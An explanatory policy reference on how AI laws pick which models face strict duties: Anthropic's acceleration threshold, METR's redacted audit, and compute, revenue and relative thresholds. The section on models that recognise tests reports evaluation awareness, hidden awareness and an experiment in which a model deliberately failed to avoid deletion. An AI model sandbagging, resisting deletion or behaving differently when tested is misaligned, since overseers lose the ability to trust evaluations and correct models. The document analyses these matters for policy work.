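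A similar argument arose after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 25 July, Fortune quoted two outside critics, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought that an OpenAI model involved had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. Calvin pointed out that the framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue, and asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The critics had only the published threshold and news reports, so an incident can sometimes be better public evidence of an ability than a company's tests.

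### Anthropic's factor of two

The wording of a threshold matters most when the measurement is uncertain. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, which has two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

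In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

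The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra writes that by early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

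METR's own measurement of the acceleration, published on 5 November, is consistent with either answer. Its main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio.

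The second condition is also open to interpretation. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. A company that read the policy as requiring AI alone to double progress could say it was still below the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks, based on the policy and the findings, that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

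When stricter oversight begins depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Under the "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra, Anthropic's private report would probably have been enough to trigger it in August. A company that instead waits until the best estimate is above the threshold can keep using a model for months while the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Models that recognise tests

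Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation examines whether a model behaves as intended, not how much it can do.

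OpenAI has the same problem, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answer the evaluators seem to expect.

The 96 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so in 90 per cent of real tasks, and behaves well whenever it is suspicious, it will behave well nearly all the time. But if it does so in only 5 per cent, good behaviour in the evaluation is weak evidence of how it will behave in the other 95 per cent.

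Evaluators can't count on a model to tell them when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites earlier tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent.

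Capability thresholds face a narrower problem than tests of behaviour. A high score is still good evidence of ability when a model recognises the test, but a low score may mean that the model deliberately underperformed. IAPS describes an experiment in which a model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can do this in a contrived situation, but it provides little evidence of how often models do it in real evaluations. Both Astra models succeeded on the hardest cyber range, which suggests that they weren't holding back there.

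Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test. If so, fewer signs of awareness in a newer model could mean either that it recognises tests less often or that it hides this better.

When a model underperforms, its developer may be as misled as the regulator, so a low score alone isn't gaming by the developer. It would be gaming if the developer had evidence that the model was holding back and reported the score anyway. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by having AI agents search for misbehaviour.

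### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside testing could, in principle, correct all of these problems. An independent evaluator has less reason to make a weak effort to elicit a model's capabilities, and no reason to interpret a company's threshold in the company's favour. The most ambitious attempt so far is METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026, which produced the estimate of doubled progress.

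Anthropic's terms had become more generous. Anthropic could veto publication of a review that METR released on 20 October, or redact any part of it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither and suggested only minor changes. Under the newer arrangement, METR's staff have access similar to that of employees and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

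Yet it was under the newer arrangement that Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. METR probably saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, because the later review drew on training data, forecasts and interviews, whereas the earlier one was based only on Anthropic's risk report.

METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and where they mattered. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already described the general approach, in which evaluators see what the public can't and then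 publish their reasoned conclusions.

That approach needs evaluators the public can trust. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, citing METR's small staff, social ties that METR has acknowledged, and Anthropic's ability to withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR also concedes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

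Gyges's point about authority seems the strongest, because Anthropic still influenced what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, whereas the researchers who exposed Volkswagen could drive the cars. METR's assessment is closer to an audit of the manufacturer's test data, so it could find a misleading summary but might miss weak elicitation.

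The exercise was still useful. It revealed that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to the threshold than the public wording implied, which no outsider could have learned from published scores. But Anthropic had invited the scrutiny. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that its own practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The best current practice reaches the first level, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between an auditor and a company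 it has audited. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the company's.

A government could see the redacted evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read what METR read without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

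## Combining triggers and closing loopholes

Each of the five triggers misses some dangerous cases, so lawmakers often combine two or more. The result depends heavily on whether they join them with "and" or "or".

### "And" rules and "or" rules

Suppose two triggers each cover 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both covers 64 per cent of the dangerous models and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A rule that requires either covers 96 per cent of the dangerous models, but also 36 per cent of the harmless ones. Real triggers overlap more than independent ones would, because companies that train large models tend to have large revenues. Combining them therefore changes coverage less than in this example.

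The choice between an "and" rule and an "or" rule also affects gaming. Suppose the strict tier costs a developer $2 million a year. The developer could get below the revenue threshold by delaying some contracts, which would cost $100,000, or below the compute threshold by training a weaker model, which would cost $20 million in lost sales. Under an "and" rule it needs to do only one of these, so it would delay the contracts. Under an "or" rule it would have to do both, which at $20.1 million would cost far more than complying.

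California's SB 53 uses an "and" rule for its large developers. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed an "or" rule based on money alone, set at about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its newer proposal combines the two rules and would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

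The spending test covers laboratories that have investors but no customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on regulating companies suggests a similar trigger, based on total annual spending on AI research or compute. But Anthropic's newer version no longer mentions capital spending, which may matter because a laboratory that buys $2 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years might record only $400 million a year as research spending, whereas one that rents the same chips would record the rent in full.

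### Five developers under five triggers

The five invented developers below can all cause serious harm:

- The large laboratory sells a chatbot that searches the web.
- The well-funded laboratory has no product yet and spends $2 billion a year on research.
- The open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters. The model falls just short of a dangerous-capability threshold in tests, but outsiders can retrain it. The developer spends $300 million a year on research.
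- The distiller trained a strong model cheaply on another company's outputs.
- The medical-device maker sells an insulin pump whose AI sets the dose, and a notified body has to assess the pump before sale.

| Developer | Product law requires an outside check | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue | Over 45 million EU users | Reaches a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | No | Yes (3 × 10^26) | Yes ($20 billion) | Yes (120 million) | Yes |
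| Well-funded laboratory | No | Yes (2 × 10^26) | No (none) | No (none) | Yes |
| Open-weight developer | No | Yes (4 × 10^25) | No ($40 million) | No (2 million) | No |
| Distiller | No | No (6 × 10^24) | Yes ($700 million) | No (10 million) | Yes |
| Medical-device maker | Yes | No (10^21) | Yes ($3 billion) | No (none) | No |

The product-law trigger applies only to the device maker, and the user threshold applies only to the large laboratory. The compute threshold misses the distiller and the device maker. The revenue threshold misses the well-funded laboratory and the open-weight developer, and the capability test misses the open-weight developer and the device maker.

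Joining the triggers changes who is covered:

| Rule | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million revenue (California) | Large laboratory |
| Over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending (Anthropic's proposal) | Large laboratory, well-funded laboratory |
| Over 10^25 FLOP or a dangerous capability | All except the device maker |
| Any of the five triggers | All five |

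The last rule looks best here only because the table leaves out harmless companies. The revenue trigger alone would bring in thousands of banks, retailers and hospital chains. An "or" rule is easier to defend if each trigger brings only the duties that fit the danger it is meant to catch. The device maker needs someone to check its pump's dosing software, but not to test whether that software can plan a cyberattack. EU law already works roughly this way, because product law, training compute and user numbers each trigger different duties.

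### Two-stage triggers

A regulator can also use two triggers in sequence. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. A two-stage rule might work like this:

1. Before training, a developer estimates the compute. If the estimate is above a fairly low line, it notifies the regulator.
2. The developer secures the model and the test environment on the assumption that the model is dangerous.
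3. Evaluators test the model during training and again before release.
4. If the model reaches a capability threshold, the heavy duties apply. If it doesn't, most of the precautions end.

Of the 100 invented models from the start of this reference, 40 took at least 10^24 FLOP, and nine of those were dangerous. Suppose evaluators test all 40, and the tests detect 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The strict tier then contains about eight dangerous models and three harmless ones. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own put seven dangerous models and 13 harmless ones in that tier.

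The improvement depends on how many dangerous models the tests detect. If weak elicitation reduces the detection rate to 50 per cent, the strict tier contains only four or five dangerous models, fewer than the seven caught using compute alone. To match that, the tests have to detect at least 78 per cent of the dangerous models. The first stage also excludes the small toxin-design model, so a two-stage rule needs a separate route for specialised models. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific dangers, any of which would be enough to trigger an audit.

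An older model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used compute as a temporary stand-in for capability. The bill, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, defined its tiers by how likely a system was to acquire abilities that pose major security risks. A system initially counted as low-concern if its final training run took less than 10^24 FLOP. The compute figure could therefore change without changing the tier's purpose.

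### Designating a model below the compute line

The European Commission's power to designate individual models acts as another alternative trigger in the AI Act. The Commission could use it to cover the distiller, whose model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The criteria in Annex XIII range from a model's size to its reach among businesses, and the test results would be the strongest argument for designating this model. Six months after a designation, the company can ask the Commission to reassess it.

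Designation deals with both gaming and drift, because the Commission doesn't have to prove why a capable model took so little compute. Developers also gain less by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the Commission first has to learn that the model exists. It would depend less on already knowing the company if it routinely examined every model that scored close to the leaders on a public capability index.

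### Anti-avoidance clauses and scheduled revision

An anti-avoidance clause requires a regulator to ignore arrangements that exist mainly to escape a duty. Affiliate rules do this for company structure, and the British VAT rule on artificially separated businesses goes further. A similar clause for compute could let a regulator count the compute used to generate synthetic data that was later discarded, or add together the compute of several companies that agree in advance to modify one model.

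A clause based on purpose covers only developers that set out to avoid the rules. It would not cover a developer that used less compute because its methods improved, and a company with good lawyers can usually offer a commercial reason for any arrangement. A law can instead name a technique and cover it whatever the motive. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Such a clause could have covered the distiller, but it might also have covered many harmless models, since companies often distil large models into small ones for routine tasks such as sorting emails. It also works only if the regulator can find out which model a developer distilled from.

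Scheduled revision helps keep the criteria current. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review them at least once a year. LawAI also recommends periodic reviews, along with a statement of the law's purpose and a named body that has the expertise and information to update the definition. Criteria can still become outdated between yearly reviews. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, a threshold that was right in January is 2.5 times too high by the following January, or six times too high at the highest estimate of growth.

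Reviewers will also face pressure both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a dangerous ability now takes less compute. But the number of models above the threshold grows every year, so a regulator with limited staff may want to raise it.

### Lines relative to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly the number of frontier AI models would grow. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training released models. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90 per cent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000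 times with varied assumptions to get a range for each year.

They compared fixed thresholds with a *frontier-connected* threshold, which moves with the largest model trained so far. For example, a regulator might note the largest model at the start of a quarter and, for the next three months, apply the stricter duties to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

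| End of year | Total models above 10^25 | Total models above 10^26 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table exaggerates the contrast because its first two columns of figures are running totals, while the last counts only new models. Going by the medians, about 32 new models cross a fixed line at 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028, while the number crossing the relative line stays at about 15 a year.

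Early counts fit the forecast, which implied 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The research group Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025 Epoch's total had risen to about 30, with two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023. The real counts fell within the predicted ranges, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years.

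The forecast for 2026 is much harder to check, because the leading companies keep their training compute secret. Bertuzzi estimated in April that tens of models would soon cross the EU line, which is compatible with a total of 51 to 119 but also with many other totals. Epoch's own projection, cited by the Center for Data Innovation, is roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027. That is close to Kumar and Manning's figures, but it is also a forecast. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed at or below 10^26 suggests that the middle column may be too high. It also casts doubt on the counts, which rely on outside estimates for closed models.

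A stable number of models in the strict tier suits a regulator with a fixed staff, but models outside the tier may still be unsafe. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a relative threshold set at a tenth of that is 5 × 10^25. If a competitor then trains a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 would have been in the strict tier before but now falls outside it, even though its abilities are the same. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from how much compute a model used or from its position relative to the frontier.

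Efficiency gains make this worse. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a threshold set relative to it also rises fourfold. If the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability also falls 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of the threshold to that compute grows tenfold each year. A relative threshold therefore probably suits duties that concern unknown dangers at the frontier, such as testing for new abilities. For a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, it soon exempts models that can provide it.

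A company with plenty of chips might also game a relative line by training one enormous, wasteful model, which would raise the line and move its other models out of the tier. That would be very expensive, and a regulator could block it by requiring that the reference model also be among the most capable.

Relative lines can use capability instead of compute. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They mention a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, under which a model is at the frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If progress stalled, new models would no longer beat year-old ones, and models would gradually drop out of the tier without having become safer.

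### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The choice of threshold became a national argument in October 2026, when a draft federal bill based on Anthropic's framework leaked. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

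Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Under that threshold, smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards designed for much stronger systems, which the largest companies could more easily afford.

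Anthropic's account of frontier models is very different from Sacks's. If some of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan disclosed four days later, the proposed threshold is at most ten times below them, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them. Sacks's figure puts the leading models well above 10^26, so that threshold would cover them.

Both could be partly right if Sacks was describing only the very largest runs. If Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's biggest models are correct, the frontier is between the two accounts and moving towards Sacks's. Neither side has published compute figures for particular models. A government could settle the question by requiring the leading developers to report those figures confidentially.

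Sacks's point about start-ups depends more on money than on compute. By the earlier estimate for Nvidia's A100 chips, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 22 million chip-hours, which would cost $33 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. A successful start-up could raise that much. But under Anthropic's framework, no duty would apply unless the company also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and few people would call that a small start-up.

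His word "eventually" strengthens the objection, because Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry, so more companies will pass it each year. According to Lawfare, start-ups also dispute that revenue exemptions free them from the compliance burden, possibly because large customers may demand the same documents from every supplier, even when the law doesn't.

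Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Liability doesn't depend on tiers, so companies have no threshold to game, and those of any size have a reason to be careful. But courts award damages only after the harm, and a small developer that contributed to a catastrophe could never pay for it. The well-funded laboratory and the distiller would both be liable in principle, but nobody would have examined their models beforehand.

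Moving the threshold to 10^25 would also leave the Hugging Face problem unsolved, because Anthropic's framework still requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, agreed in October that it was probably time to re-evaluate the risk thresholds, which the draft bill had taken from California law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply in full and considers the bill too weak, so Anthropic faces criticism from both directions.

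### The case for a moving definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues against relying on any fixed number. It sees no strong technical basis for the existing ones, and points out that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that figure. It says that threshold will soon cover hundreds of models that nobody meant to include, and will miss efficient or distilled models with the same abilities.

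It therefore argues that Congress should tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by defining "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy has the problems of capability tests. Someone has to elicit the model's abilities, and the developer learns its model's tier late. The proposal also has the standards body consult the private sector, which knows the models best but would also benefit most from a lenient definition. Keeping a low compute threshold as the first stage would reduce the first two problems, since developers would at least know in advance which models the government intended to test.

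### Discretion and predictability

Designation and moving definitions give officials more room for judgement. A developer can't stop just below a line it can't see, and an official can account for a new training method without waiting for a new law. Judgement can also reward safety directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. Companies would then have a reason to agree on a safer training method even if it were ten times less efficient. A compute threshold discourages such a method, because its extra compute could push a model over the line.

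Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal regime if it is done well. But they warn that it is less robust than simpler rules to government malice or incompetence, because risk assessment is subjective.

In 2026, amid concern about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, the White House used existing export control law to order the company to suspend access for foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid the risk of breaking the order, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Domestic users therefore lost access too, because the company couldn't be sure what would count as compliance.

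*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, civil liberties lawyers Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. A published threshold at least applies equally to the government's supporters and its critics.

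Anthropic's framework is designed to limit an agency's discretion. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own view of the danger. It would have to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and might have to ask a court to impose any remedy.

Mowshowitz objects that this is too slow for a model that could do irreversible harm. He would let the government stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also notes that the evaluator, whom the developer chooses, may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The case for his version is stronger where the harm couldn't be undone, provided the review is quick. Wrongly blocking a model would cost its developer perhaps weeks of sales, and a court could limit that loss by setting a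 short deadline.

Discretion is less troubling when officials use it to lighten duties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt developers from audits, so that a low threshold would burden harmless developers less. The risk is favouritism, which would be easier to spot if officials published their reasons.

Developers need clear criteria and a fast appeal for designations that add duties. The EU's record on speed is poor. The General Court ruled on Stripchat's challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act more than a year after the designation had ended.
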